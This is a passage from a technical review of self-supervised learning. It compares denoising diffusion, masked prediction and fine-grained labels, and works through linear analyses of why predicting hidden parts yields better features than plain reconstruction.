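The best noise level lies between the extremes but much closer to the clean end, and too much noise lowers accuracy far more than too little. On a subset of ImageNet, the accuracy of a large diffusion transformer peaked at 76.1% with $\sigma = 0.205$, compared with 73.5% at 0.010 and 49.3% at 1.234.

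They argue that more noise makes the network discard more of the faint, class-irrelevant detail, which helps a classifier until the class itself becomes hard to recognise. Damage to the input can't fully explain the peak, because accuracy still peaked at a middle setting when they fed the network clean images and changed only its noise-level setting. But in synthetic data with widely separated classes, accuracy was highest with the least noise. With only 4,096 training images, the peak appeared early in training and then faded as the network began to memorise them.

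Finding the best noise level normally takes labels, but Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) describe a way to do it without them in *Evaluating the Representation Space of Diffusion Models via Self-Supervised Principles*. They make several altered, noisy copies of each image and split the features into a part the copies share and a part that varies between them. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, classification accuracy was highest at the noise levels where the shared part was most dominant. At low noise the varying part was larger, which makes sense if the network needs it to restore individual pixels.

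### What a diffusion model needs for good features

The denoising diffusion autoencoder (DDAE), an influential early test of diffusion features from 2023, used ordinary diffusion models trained to generate images without labels and added no separate encoder. A linear probe on their intermediate layers reached 95.9% on CIFAR-10 and 50.0% on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, which was comparable to contrastive methods and masked autoencoders. Others had already used diffusion features to label pixels. But these results don't show which aspect of a diffusion model is responsible for the features.

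Chen, Liu and colleagues addressed this by changing a modern diffusion model step by step until it resembled a classical denoising autoencoder. They started from DiT-L, a 24-layer diffusion transformer that adds noise to a compressed version of the image rather than to the pixels. A separately trained network produces the compressed version. Each change in the table builds on the one above it, and the scores are linear-probe accuracies on ImageNet.

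| Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 57.5% |
| No class labels as input | 62.5% |
| Compression network trained on reconstruction alone, without two extra losses | 59.0% |
| Less training on very noisy images | 63.4% |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) in place of the compression network | 65.1% |
| Predict clean data instead of noise | 62.4% |
| No scaling of the input; input and output as ordinary images | 63.9% |
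| Predict the original image, including what PCA discards | 64.5% |
| A single noise level | 61.5% |

The first two figures come from training that used labels, so they don't count as self-supervised. One of the two discarded losses also relied on a network trained with ImageNet labels, and removing that loss alone lowered the score by about four points. Some of the apparent quality of off-the-shelf diffusion features may therefore come from labels.

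The generated images got much worse as the features improved. FID, a measure of how much generated images differ from real ones, rose from 11.6 for the starting model to 93.2 for the 63.4% model. Much of the original training used very noisy images, which help a model start generating an image from pure noise but apparently contribute less to its features.

Adding the noise in a space with few dimensions was the only essential ingredient. The experiments compared four compression methods, ranging from a deep convolutional network to plain PCA, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation between patches and describes each patch by how much of each pattern it contains. All four gave their best results with only 16 or 32 numbers per patch, compared with 768 raw pixel values. When noise was added directly to the pixel values, accuracy fell to 23.6%.

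A likely reason is that pixel noise is too easy to remove locally. Noise in one pixel is independent of noise in the next, so averaging 16 neighbouring pixels cuts its standard deviation to a quarter and loses little detail where the true colours are similar. Noise on a PCA component changes a pattern that covers the whole patch, so averaging within the patch can't remove it. The network has to draw on other patches, as it does when MAE hides whole patches. The effect of shrinking the images fits this explanation. Shrinking removes redundant pixels, and of the versions with pixel noise, the one with images of 64 by 64 pixels and 48 values per patch did best.

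After 1,600 passes through the data, the simplified model, called l-DAE, came close to MAE:

| Method | Linear probe, ViT-B | Linear probe, ViT-L | Fine-tuning, ViT-B | Fine-tuning, ViT-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 76.7% | 77.6% | 83.2% | 84.1% |
| MAE | 68.0% | 75.8% | 83.6% | 85.9% |
| l-DAE | 66.6% | 75.0% | 83.7% | 84.7% |

Adding noise can therefore produce good features, as masking does. Masking takes less compute, however, because MAE's encoder processes only a quarter of the patches, while l-DAE must process all of them.

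More recent comparisons are mixed. On about 100 ImageNet classes, Li, Zhang and colleagues measured accuracies of 77.6% for a released diffusion transformer, 73.7% for MAE and 67.2% for EDM, a U-Net diffusion model. The transformer's lead is weak evidence about denoising, because the model belongs to the same family as the starting model above and was trained with class labels. Combining probes from five noise levels raised EDM to 72.0%, which suggests that the levels carry partly different information.

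Other researchers add a second network or a second objective. In *High-Performance Self-Supervised Learning by Joint Training of Flow Matching*, Ukita and Okita (2025) argue that generation and recognition conflict within a single network, because generation must reproduce detail that recognition should ignore. They therefore train an encoder on the clean input and pass its output to a separate flow-matching network for generation. The encoder learns features that help the generator. On PAMAP2, a dataset of wearable-sensor recordings, a classifier on the frozen encoder identified people's activities with 84.7% accuracy, compared with 81.7% for a diffusion version of the same design and 81.1% for a version of DINO.

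Xu and colleagues review work in the opposite direction, where good features speed up the training of generative models. REPA pushes the middle layers of a diffusion transformer towards the patch features of DINOv2, a successor of DINO, which made training more than 17 times faster. Denoising alone evidently learns these features slowly. A follow-up, HASTE, found that matching DINOv2's features helps early in training but can do harm after about 400,000 steps, when the model needs fine detail that those features don't contain. This is some of the more direct evidence that denoising and self-distillation favour different information.

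### Sharing weights across noise levels

A diffusion model uses the same weights at every noise level. Li, Zhang and colleagues compared this with training a separate denoiser for each level, using ten denoisers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that covered noise from 0.002 to 3.257. The single diffusion model had better features at every level, and the difference was largest at low noise.

At very low noise, denoisers trained on a single noise level came close to copying their input. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, as is common in these models, noise of 0.002 is about a quarter of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary digital image, so returning the input unchanged is nearly perfect. A denoiser trained only at this level scored 32.3% on CIFAR-10. Randomly switching off units during training, a standard way to discourage copying, raised the score to 38.1% at best, and rescaling the network's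 inputs, outputs and loss as EDM does raised it to 49.2%. Training the same network on noise levels of 0.002, 0.012 and 0.102 together raised it to 58.6%.

Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to an "ensemble" effect, in which the tasks at different noise levels improve one another's features, but they call these results preliminary. A simpler explanation may be that the low-noise features benefit from sharing weights with a network that is also trained on a much harder task, since the strongest of the three noise levels is about 50 times the weakest.

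The results of Chen, Liu and colleagues support that interpretation. Their single-level model, which used heavy noise ($\sigma \approx 0.58$) on PCA components, scored only three points lower than the version with many levels. They liken using multiple noise levels to data augmentation, because it helps but isn't what makes the method work. Sharing therefore seems to matter most when a noise level would be too easy on its own, and one well-chosen level provides most of the benefit.

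### Masked diffusion for text

Adding a small Gaussian number to a word makes no sense, so diffusion models for text need a different kind of noise. The common choice, as Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026), in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, explain, is masking. The noise level $t$ becomes the probability that any given token is hidden, so $t = 0$ leaves the text intact and $t = 1$ hides all of it. With $\mathcal{M}_t$ for the hidden positions and $\mathbf{x}_t$ for the masked text, the loss is

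$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{U}(0,1)}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}_t}\left[ \frac{1}{t} \sum_{i \in \mathcal{M}_t} -\log p_\theta(x_i \mid \mathbf{x}_t) \right]$$

The sum is BERT's loss. With $t$ fixed at 0.15, the factor $1/t$ is a constant of about 6.7, which doesn't change the best weights, so the objective is masked language modelling at BERT's ratio with mask tokens only. Drawing $t$ at random averages this loss over all masking ratios. Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models*, derived this result from the general theory of diffusion.

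The factor $1/t$ comes from how the model generates text, starting with every token masked and revealing them gradually as $t$ falls to zero. During a tiny step $dt$, each token that is still hidden has a probability of $dt/t$ of being revealed, so the loss weights its prediction error by $1/t$. In a text of 100 tokens, $t = 0.1$ hides about ten tokens, each with a weight of 10, and $t = 0.9$ hides about ninety, each with a weight of 1.1, so every masking ratio has the same total weight. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that this weighting makes the loss an upper bound on the negative log-probability the model gives to the text, so lowering it trains a proper generative model. Some models use a different weighting, such as *dQwen3.5* (2026), which weights all hidden tokens equally and so shifts training towards heavily masked text.

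The full range of masking ratios is less attractive for learning features. Dong and colleagues treat masked diffusion as the extreme case of their own random masking. They argue for a narrower range because the error in their linear model gets much worse when nearly nothing or nearly everything is hidden. They also cite a test in which training BERT further with the masked diffusion loss did not improve its results on later tasks. Masked language modelling and masked diffusion are similar enough that *BERT Is Already a Denoiser* (2026) turns encoders trained with the former into text generators.

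Uniform-state diffusion gives text a closer counterpart to Gaussian noise. It replaces some tokens with random ones from the vocabulary, without marking which ones it replaced. BERT does this to a few of its tokens, whereas uniform-state diffusion continues until the whole sequence is random. According to Kuleshov and colleagues, masked models usually train faster and predict text better, while uniform-state models are better at correcting their own mistakes, since any word in their input may be an error.

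## In what sense these are fine-grained prediction tasks

A training task can be fine-grained because each prediction has many possible answers or because each example requires many predictions. An ImageNet label has 1,000 possible answers, while one of BERT's hidden words has about 30,000. A labelled photograph requires one prediction, while a full-length BERT sequence requires about 77.

Researchers use "fine-grained" in two senses. *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (Hong, Cui and colleagues, 2023) defines granularity as the number of classes. *Masked Image Modeling with Denoising Contrast* (2022) uses "fine-grained" for the step from one prediction per image to one per patch.

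### Counting the bits

Choosing among $K$ equally likely answers takes $\log_2 K$ bits, and $n$ independent choices take $n \log_2 K$. This gives an upper bound on the information in the targets of one example:

| Task | Possible answers | Predictions per example | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the ImageNet class | 1,000 | 1 | 10 bits |
| Picking one image out of ImageNet | 1.28 million | 1 | 20 bits |
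| Predicting codes for hidden patches | 8,192 | 75 | 975 bits |
| Predicting hidden words | 30,000 | 77 | 1,150 bits |
| Predicting every next word | 30,000 | 511 | 7,600 bits |

The third row describes methods like *BEiT* (2021), which hides about 40% of the patches and predicts a discrete code for each hidden patch instead of its pixels. The vocabulary size of 8,192 codes comes from *mc-BEiT* (2022), a later variant.

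Contrastive learning is close to the second row, although a batch of 4,096 images has only 8,191 candidates for the matching view, or 13 bits. A single patch code also has 13 bits, so the large difference between the two methods is in the number of predictions.

These bounds are a poor guide to how much a network learns. If each colour value has 256 levels, MAE's 112,896 hidden values come to about 900,000 bits, more than 900 times the figure for patch codes. Yet a ViT-B encoder pre-trained for 800 passes through ImageNet and then fine-tuned scores 83.3% with MAE and 83.2% with BEiT, according to figures collected in *Masked Image Modeling with Denoising Contrast*.

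The useful information is far smaller because answers are not equally likely, neighbouring targets overlap, and part of every answer is unpredictable. Wettig and colleagues report how uncertain their largest model remained about a hidden word after training. With 15% of the tokens hidden, its perplexity was 17.7, so it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 18 equally likely words. That is 4.1 bits of uncertainty out of roughly 15. The uncertainty was 6.1 bits with 40% hidden and 10.2 bits with 80% hidden. In each case the model had learned to predict the remainder of the 15 bits, but some of that takes no understanding of the sentence, since "the" is a good guess almost anywhere.

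### Does the number of answers matter, or the number of predictions?

Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *ELECTRA*, ran an experiment that nearly separates the two. A small masked language model fills the hidden positions with plausible words, and the main network then judges whether each word in the sentence is the original. There are only two possible answers. They compared this with networks that had to name the original word, and they computed the loss either on the replaced 15% of positions or on all of them. The average scores on GLUE, the collection of language tasks, were:

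| | Loss on 15% of positions | Loss on all positions |
|---|---|---|
| Name the original word | 82.4 | 84.3 |
| Original or replaced? | 82.4 | 85.0 |

When the network made predictions at 15% of positions, choosing between two answers (77 bits in total) worked as well as choosing from a whole vocabulary (1,150 bits). Predicting at every position added about two points or more, which fits the earlier finding that a higher prediction rate helps when the corruption rate stays the same.

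The network still needs a good idea of which word belongs in each position to answer the yes-or-no question, because the replacements are plausible. Exact word prediction also influences the result, because the small model learns by predicting exact words and shares its word vectors with the main network.

Images provide weaker evidence of the same kind. *Masked Image Modeling with Denoising Contrast* trains a network to identify which of the image's own 196 patches belongs in a hidden position. This choice involves 7.6 bits, compared with 13 for a BEiT code. The paper's ViT-B encoder scored 83.7% after 800 passes, half a point above BEiT, but the two methods also differ in their targets and in how they alter the images.

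This is a problem for the usual explanation of why masked prediction should teach diverse features, because that explanation comes from work on the number of classes.

### The argument from fine labels

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Coarse labels let a network stop at common features.
2. Finer labels force it to learn rarer ones as well.
3. Masked prediction and denoising act like finer labels.
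4. Therefore masked prediction and denoising teach rarer features.

Hong and colleagues prove a version of the first two premises. Their example is telling cats from dogs. Ear shape separates most of the pictures, and every cat has cat ears. A Persian's coat is also evidence of a cat, but only Persians have it. A network trained with only the labels "cat" and "dog" can classify nearly all the pictures correctly from the ears, but it then fails on a close-up of fur.

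In their data model, which adapts the "multi-view" theory of features, an image is a set of patches, each a vector of $d$ numbers. There are two broad classes, and each has $k$ subclasses. Every broad class $y$ has a common feature $\mathbf{v}_y$, and every subclass $c$ has its own feature $\mathbf{v}_{y,c}$. All these vectors have equal length and are at right angles to one another. An easy image contains about equally many patches of two kinds,

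$$\alpha\,\mathbf{v}_y + \boldsymbol{\zeta} \quad\text{and}\quad \alpha\,\mathbf{v}_{y,c} + \boldsymbol{\zeta}, \qquad \alpha \approx 1,$$

where $\boldsymbol{\zeta}$ is Gaussian noise, and its remaining patches are pure noise. A hard image lacks the common feature and has some distracting patches, including faint traces of the other class's common feature.

The network has two layers and trains on easy images only. The theorems, which Hong, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?*, restate with a fuller account of the proof, are as follows:

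- **Coarse labels.** If $k$ is not too small, the training loss and the error on easy images approach zero as $d$ grows. The error on hard images stays above a fixed constant, however long training runs within a number of steps polynomial in $d$.
- **Fine labels.** If $k$ is also at most about $d^{0.4}$, the error on the cat-or-dog question approaches zero for easy and hard images alike.

The proof tracks the neurons that respond to each feature. At the start, all features get about the same response. With coarse labels, a subclass feature appears in only one in $k$ images of its class, so its neurons grow about $k$ times more slowly than those for the common feature. With ten breeds of cat, for example, by the time the response to ears has reached 5, which on its own gives "cat" a probability of 99.3%, the response to a Persian coat is only about 0.5. The loss is now close to zero, so almost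 no gradient remains to strengthen the coat response. With breed labels, every image labelled "Persian" has both the ears and the coat, so the two responses grow at similar speeds.

Both theorems concern classes defined by people and labeled without errors. Neither covers a network that predicts hidden parts of its input. Hong and colleagues also acknowledge that training only on easy images exaggerates the effect.

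### How well the first two premises hold in practice

In one experiment, Hong and colleagues pre-trained a ViT-B on ImageNet-21k, which is about ten times the size of the usual ImageNet, with its labels merged to different degrees. They then fine-tuned it on the usual ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

| Labels in pre-training | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 21,843 | 82.5% |
| 5,995 | 81.3% |
| 2,281 | 80.3% |
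| 519 | 77.5% |
| 160 | 75.5% |
| 38 | 72.8% |

The same network scored 77.9% when trained on the 1,000 classes alone, so the additional images brought no benefit when training used 519 labels. But the final task has 1,000 classes, which puts the coarser label sets at a disadvantage.

Their test on iNaturalist, a dataset of animals, plants and other living things, is cleaner because the images stay the same and the final task has only 11 broad groups. The error was 5.25% after pre-training on those 11 labels, 4.79% with 1,103 finer labels and 4.84% with 6,485. Repeated runs differed by only about 0.05 points, so the gain is real, though small. In a further test, where the task was to tell whether a picture shows a living thing, the error fell from 7.90% after pre-training with two labels to 6.56% with 21,843, but that comparison used only one pre-training run per label set.

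The first premise looks too strong given older results. Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016), in *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, merged ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 127 coarse ones and trained a convolutional network on each set. After fine-tuning, the coarse version scored 55.5 on object detection, against 58.3 for the full set and 41.3 without pre-training. On scene recognition, the scores were 48.7, 52.2 and 35.7. The coarse labels provided about four fifths of the benefit of pre-training on the full set. The coarse network could also tell apart fine classes it had no labels for, with accuracy only about 15% lower than a network trained on them.

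In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with five labels, each covering two of the ten classes. By clustering its last-layer representations, they could reconstruct the original ten labels. A linear classifier trained on the reconstructed labels reached 93% accuracy, about what the network achieves when trained on all ten. This is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems, because the pairs were arbitrary, such as aeroplane with dog, and had no obvious common feature that the network could learn instead of distinguishing the two classes.

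As for the second premise, Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2025), in *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, show exactly what finer labels add to the loss. If a network gives all cats together a probability $P$ and Persians a probability $p$, then for a picture of a Persian

$$-\log p = -\log P - \log \frac{p}{P}.$$

The first term on the right is the loss with coarse labels, and the second is the error within the class. With $P = 0.9$ and $p = 0.3$, the first is 0.11 and the second is 1.20, so training continues to change the network long after it can recognise a cat.

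Training on fine labels doesn't always raise accuracy on the coarse task. In tests with small networks, fine labels never helped to separate cats and dogs from cars and trucks, since the difference between a cat and a dog is irrelevant there. They did help when the groups were cats with trucks and dogs with cars. The gain also depends on the number of coarse classes. In *Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification* (2019), it became negligible on CIFAR-100, which has 100 fine classes, once there were more than 15 coarse ones. These results show limits to how useful the additional features are, but they don't show that the network failed to learn them.

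### Are hidden words and patches like finer labels?

The third premise is almost literally true for words. BERT's loss is a classification loss with the missing word as the label, so the equation above applies to any grouping of the words in its vocabulary. A network that assigns nearly all its probability to adjectives after "my dog is" still has a considerable loss until it predicts which adjective.

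It is less clear whether these labels suit later tasks. *Predict and Reconstruct* (2026) argues that predicting the exact word pushes the encoder to retain more word-level detail and less of the broader meaning. Predicting "big" where the text has "large" counts as an error in training, though few tasks depend on the difference.

Pixels are a harder case because there are no classes, and the squared error weights each feature by how much it changes the pixel values, regardless of its meaning. Some details, such as the position of each blade of grass, can't be predicted at all. Others are predictable but of little use. For example, when Xie and colleagues shrank SimMIM's target to 12 by 12 pixels, accuracy hardly changed, so most of the target values apparently contributed little to classification.

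In the iNaturalist experiments of Hong and colleagues, the effect of fine labels depended heavily on what the labels meant. The 11 broad labels gave an error of 5.25%, while random labels gave 6.1% to 6.6%. Hong and colleagues also made labels automatically, by clustering the images according to the features of another network, CLIP. Clustering within each broad group gave errors of 5.14% to 5.37%, and clustering across the whole dataset gave 5.42% to 5.60%. Fine labels that people had not designed therefore helped little or not at all, which is a reason for caution about any method that takes its targets from the data.

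A denoising network predicts every pixel, but when the noise is weak it can do so by nearly copying its input. Denoising is therefore comparable to training on fine-grained labels only when the noise is stronger.

A prediction task can have many possible answers and still leave out useful information. Contrastive learning treats every image as its own class, which is the finest labelling possible, but these labels carry no information about which images belong together. Even very coarse labels supply some. In *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Coarse Labels* (2020), the nearest neighbour of an ImageNet picture was from the same class 42.8% of the time after contrastive training. Training on 11 coarse classes alone did worse, but adding them to the contrastive task raised the figure to 51.4%.

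Next-word prediction has targets as fine-grained as those of masked prediction and makes more than six times as many predictions per sequence. Any advantage of masking therefore can't come from granularity, and more likely comes from using the words on both sides of the target. More predictions may still help within next-word training. *Look Ahead or Look Around?* (2024) tested a version with several targets for the same context, which improved accuracy both with a linear probe and after fine-tuning on 1% of the labels.

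When a hidden patch of plain sky is surrounded by visible sky, the network can predict its 768 pixel values, or its code out of 8,192, by continuing the surrounding blue. Similarly, a language model can predict a hidden "Hong" from a visible "Kong", an example that Wettig and colleagues discuss. Raising the masking ratio from 15% to 40% made it eight times as likely that the whole of such a phrase was hidden, in which case the model had to use the rest of the sentence. Each hidden token has the same number of possible answers either way, but what the model has to learn depends on what remains visible.

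The theorems rely on two effects of fine labels, and only the first clearly carries over to masked prediction. The first is that the loss stays high after the network has learned the common features, so training continues. The second is that fine labels make a rare feature frequent within its own class, and nothing in MAE's loss does this. A Persian cat's coat is as rare among hidden patches as it is in the dataset, so it has correspondingly little effect on the average error. The claim that masked prediction teaches rarer features therefore rests on an analogy with a proved result about labelled classes. The analogy is close for words but loose for pixels, and a proof for images would have to start from which rare features help to predict the hidden patches.

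## Why predicting hidden parts differs from copying the input

An autoencoder with a small representation cannot copy its input, because the representation has room for only part of the information. Balestriero and LeCun (2024) argue in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* that training with squared error makes the network keep the wrong part. It keeps whatever changes the pixel values most, which in photographs is often nuisance variance, meaning variation that is irrelevant to the task, such as the brightness of a background.

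### What plain reconstruction rewards

The linear case makes the objection exact. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be an input with mean zero and $\Sigma$ its covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each value on the diagonal and the covariances between different values elsewhere. Suppose the representation is a single number, $\mathbf{r}^\top\mathbf{x}$, where $\mathbf{r}$ is a direction of length 1. The network rebuilds the input as $Q\,\mathbf{r}\,(\mathbf{r}^\top\mathbf{x})$, with $Q$ a scale that it also learns. The expected error is

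$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{x} - Q\,\mathbf{r}\,\mathbf{r}^\top\mathbf{x} \rVert^2 = \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma - 2Q\,\mathbf{r}^\top\Sigma\,\mathbf{r} + Q^2\,\mathbf{r}^\top\Sigma\,\mathbf{r}.$$

The best scale is $Q = 1$, which lowers the error by $\mathbf{r}^\top\Sigma\,\mathbf{r}$. This is the variance of the data along $\mathbf{r}$, so the best direction is the one in which the data vary most. With $K$ numbers in the representation, the network keeps the $K$ directions of largest variance, as PCA does.

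To test whether these directions are useful for recognition, Balestriero and LeCun filtered the images of TinyImageNet before training a classifier on them. A small convolutional network reached 45% accuracy on images that kept only the top directions, which account for 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% on images that kept only the bottom directions, which account for 20%. (The two sets overlap a little, so the shares add up to more than 100%.) The top directions are still useful, since guessing would give 0.5%. The test also measures what a classifier can learn from filtered pixels, which isn't quite the same as what an autoencoder learns.

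How well a representation learned for reconstruction serves classification depends on the images. For seven datasets, Balestriero and LeCun calculated how well a linear classifier could do with the best representation of each size for reconstruction. For pictures without a background, a representation a fifth the size of the input was enough for classification. The match between reconstruction and classification was worse for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10, which has similar images but fewer classes. For TinyImageNet, the match improved only in proportion to the size of the representation, so the representation had to be as large as the input.

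A larger representation has room for the low-variance directions too, but the network learns them late because they contribute little to the error and so have little effect on the gradient. In natural images, the variance falls exponentially from one direction to the next. Balestriero and LeCun tracked the error of several deep autoencoders along each direction and found that the networks learned the highest-variance ones first. They see this as one reason MAE needs such long training, with scores still rising after 1,600 passes through ImageNet.

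They also trained pairs of autoencoders with the same architecture on ten ImageNet classes, adding a classification loss to one autoencoder in each pair. Reconstruction errors were the same on training and test images, but classification accuracy at a given error ranged from 50% to almost 90%. An autoencoder can therefore have a low reconstruction error whether its features are good or poor.

### Why the kind of noise matters

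Denoising changes what the network can gain from each direction. Suppose the data have variance $\lambda$ along some direction and the corruption adds noise of variance $\nu$ to it. The best linear estimate multiplies the noisy value by $\lambda/(\lambda+\nu)$, and keeping this direction lowers the error by

$$\frac{\lambda^2}{\lambda+\nu}.$$

Gaussian noise of equal strength on every pixel has the same $\nu$ in every direction. The expression grows with $\lambda$, so this noise doesn't change the ranking of the directions. With $\nu = 1$, for example, two directions with variances of 4 and 1 lower the error by 3.2 and 0.5, and the network keeps the first. Balestriero and LeCun prove that in the linear model such noise, at any strength, makes no difference to any later task.

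For CIFAR-100, masking brought the representation closer to what classification needs, mostly when the representation was small. For a dataset of handwritten Arabic digits, where plain reconstruction already suited classification, masking did harm unless it hid single pixels. The best patch size also varied between datasets and is difficult to choose without labels.

The result about Gaussian noise doesn't extend to deep networks, since diffusion models learn by removing such noise and their features are useful for classifying images. A linear denoiser shrinks each direction by a fixed factor, whereas a deep one can adapt its prediction to the picture. Still, in ImageNet experiments by Chen, Liu and colleagues, adding noise to raw pixels gave much worse features than adding it along only a few directions per patch. The proof doesn't cover this second kind of noise, because it isn't equally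 strong in every direction.

### What changes when the target is hidden

Medina Moreira and colleagues answer the objection for masking by working out what the masked loss rewards. They keep the network with one number in its representation, hide each input value with probability $\rho$ and count the error on hidden values only. Let $\chi_i$ be 1 if value $i$ is hidden and 0 if it is visible. The prediction for a hidden value is

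$$\hat{x}_i = Q\,r_i \sum_j (1-\chi_j)\,r_j x_j.$$

Expanding the squared error gives a term linear in $Q$, as before:

$$-2Q\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i,j} \chi_i(1-\chi_j)\,r_i r_j x_i x_j\Big].$$

For two different values, $\chi_i(1-\chi_j)$ averages to $\rho(1-\rho)$, the probability that the first is hidden and the second visible. When $i = j$ it is always zero, because no value can be hidden and visible at once. All the variances on the diagonal of $\Sigma$ therefore drop out. If "reward" means whatever multiplies $-2Q$ in the loss, the two objectives compare as follows:

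$$\text{plain: } \mathbf{r}^\top\Sigma\,\mathbf{r} \qquad\qquad \text{masked: } \rho(1-\rho)\,\mathbf{r}^\top(\Sigma - \mathrm{diag}\,\Sigma)\,\mathbf{r}$$

Take an input of three values with covariance matrix

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1.2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first two values share a common cause of variance 1, and each has independent noise of variance 0.2. The third is pure noise. Consider the shared direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ and the noisy direction $(0,0,1)$:

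| Direction | Plain reward | Masked reward, before the factor $\rho(1-\rho)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 2.2 | 1 |
| Noisy | 4 | 0 |

Plain reconstruction spends its one number on the noise. Under masking the noise is worth nothing, since no visible value helps to predict it.

The masked loss also has a penalty term, $Q^2 H(\mathbf{r})$, which grows when the prediction relies on noisy inputs. Here

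$$H(\mathbf{r}) = \mathbb{E}_\chi\Big[\Big(\sum_i \chi_i r_i^2\Big)\,\mathbf{r}_{\text{vis}}^\top\,\Sigma\,\mathbf{r}_{\text{vis}}\Big],$$

where $\mathbf{r}_{\text{vis}}$ is $\mathbf{r}$ with its hidden entries set to zero. At the best scale, the error falls by the square of the reward divided by $H$. For the shared direction $H$ is 0.6, leaving out the factor $\rho(1-\rho)$ again, so the error falls by 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67. The best scale is also 1.67, which means that the network predicts the first value as 1.67 × ½ ≈ 0.83 times the second. That is the ordinary regression coefficient, 1/1.2.

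If a fifth of the squared weight moves to the noisy value, with half the values hidden, the reward falls only from 1 to 0.8, but the penalty more than doubles, to about 1.3, and the gain drops from 1.67 to about 0.49. The penalty thus pushes the network towards cleaner inputs, although no label marks which ones are clean.

This depends on leaving the visible values out of the loss. If the loss counted every value, the reward would be $(1-\rho)\,\mathbf{r}^\top\Sigma\,\mathbf{r}$, which ranks directions exactly as plain reconstruction does. The penalty would change as well, but in the example the noisy direction would still have the larger gain at a masking ratio of 75%, 1.0 against 0.83. SimMIM and MAE both lost accuracy when their loss covered the whole image, perhaps partly for this reason. It may also help explain why Balestriero and LeCun, whose linear analysis counts the error on all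 pixels, found such uneven benefits from masking.

### A recovery theorem

Medina Moreira and colleagues turn this argument into a theorem about learning from a limited number of examples. Each example has $d$ values,

$$x_i = \sqrt{\beta/d}\;h\,u_i + \sqrt{\gamma_i}\,z_i,$$

where $\mathbf{u}$ is a pattern common to all examples, $h$ is how strongly it appears in this one, $\beta$ sets its overall strength and $z_i$ is independent noise. The noise variance $\gamma_i$ differs from one value to the next but is the same in all examples. The network never learns these variances directly. The question is whether the learned direction has any lasting similarity to $\mathbf{u}$ as $d$ grows. The assumptions are:

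- The entries of $\mathbf{u}$, the strengths $h$ and the noise $z_i$ are independent standard Gaussian numbers.
- The number of examples $n$ grows in proportion to $d$, so that $n/d$ approaches a constant $\alpha$, while $\beta$ and $\rho$ stay fixed.
- The variances $\gamma_i$ come from a fixed distribution with mean 1, a finite second moment and a lower bound above zero.
- The network is linear, has no penalty on its weights and minimises the loss averaged over all possible masks.

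Under these assumptions, there is a finite $A$ such that, whenever $\alpha > A$, with probability approaching 1 every global minimum of the masked loss has a squared cosine similarity to $\mathbf{u}$ above some fixed positive number.

Plain reconstruction fails on the same data if the noise variances have no upper limit. Its squared similarity to $\mathbf{u}$ then goes to zero for every $\alpha$, however large. The reason is simple: the variance along $\mathbf{u}$ stays near $1+\beta$, while the noisiest of the $d$ values gets noisier without limit as $d$ grows, and sooner or later it dominates the top principal component. If the variances have a maximum $\gamma_+$, the failure needs two further conditions,

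$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{\gamma_+-\gamma}\Big] < 1 \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\gamma^2}{(\gamma_+-\gamma)^2}\Big] = \infty.$$

The first means the pattern is too weak to stand out from the noisiest values. The second is a technical condition on how the noise distribution thins out near its maximum.

The guarantee is weak. In a worked case with $\beta = 1$, half the values hidden and noise variances between 0.25 and 2.5, the proof requires 30,000 examples per input value and guarantees a cosine similarity of only about 0.02. Simulations with 2,000 values per example did far better, achieving substantial recovery with eleven or fewer examples per value. The theorem also concerns the minimum of the loss and doesn't guarantee that training will reach it.

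Masking has no such advantage when all the values are equally noisy, because both methods then have the same calculated threshold and similarity to $\mathbf{u}$. Even with unequal noise, dividing each value by its estimated standard deviation before running PCA generally recovered the pattern better than masking did.

A more serious limit of this model as a reply to Balestriero and LeCun is that its noise is independent from one value to the next. The largest variations in photographs, such as a bright sky or a shadow, mostly cover many pixels at once. Suppose the third value in the example were paired with another value, also with variance 4, and the two had a covariance of 3. Their shared direction would have a masked reward of 3, three times that of the useful direction. Masking removes the reward for variation that the network cannot predict from the visible part, but it still rewards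 learning a predictable background. MAE's normalised targets reduce this problem somewhat by removing the brightness and contrast of each patch.

Deep networks still benefit a great deal from hiding the target. Medina Moreira and colleagues trained ViT-B on ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes, without random cropping or flipping. The scores are the share of validation images for which a linear probe ranked the right class among its top five:

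| Training | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|
| No masking, best checkpoint | 39.0% |
| 75% hidden, the same mask for an image every time | 51.2% |
| 75% hidden, a new mask every time | 68.8% |

Choosing the checkpoint by probe accuracy favored the unmasked network. The chosen checkpoint came after just six passes through the data. After that, the reconstruction error kept falling, even on held-out images, while the features got worse. The same happened with a small convolutional autoencoder on CIFAR-10.

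This fits the finding that reconstruction error is a poor guide to feature quality, but not the idea that useful features are learned last. The amount of compression may explain the difference. ViT-B represents each patch's 768 pixel values with a vector of 768 numbers, so the network can copy every patch unchanged. The autoencoder on CIFAR-10 compresses 3,072 values into 2,048 numbers, which is only a mild bottleneck.

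### New masks for the same examples

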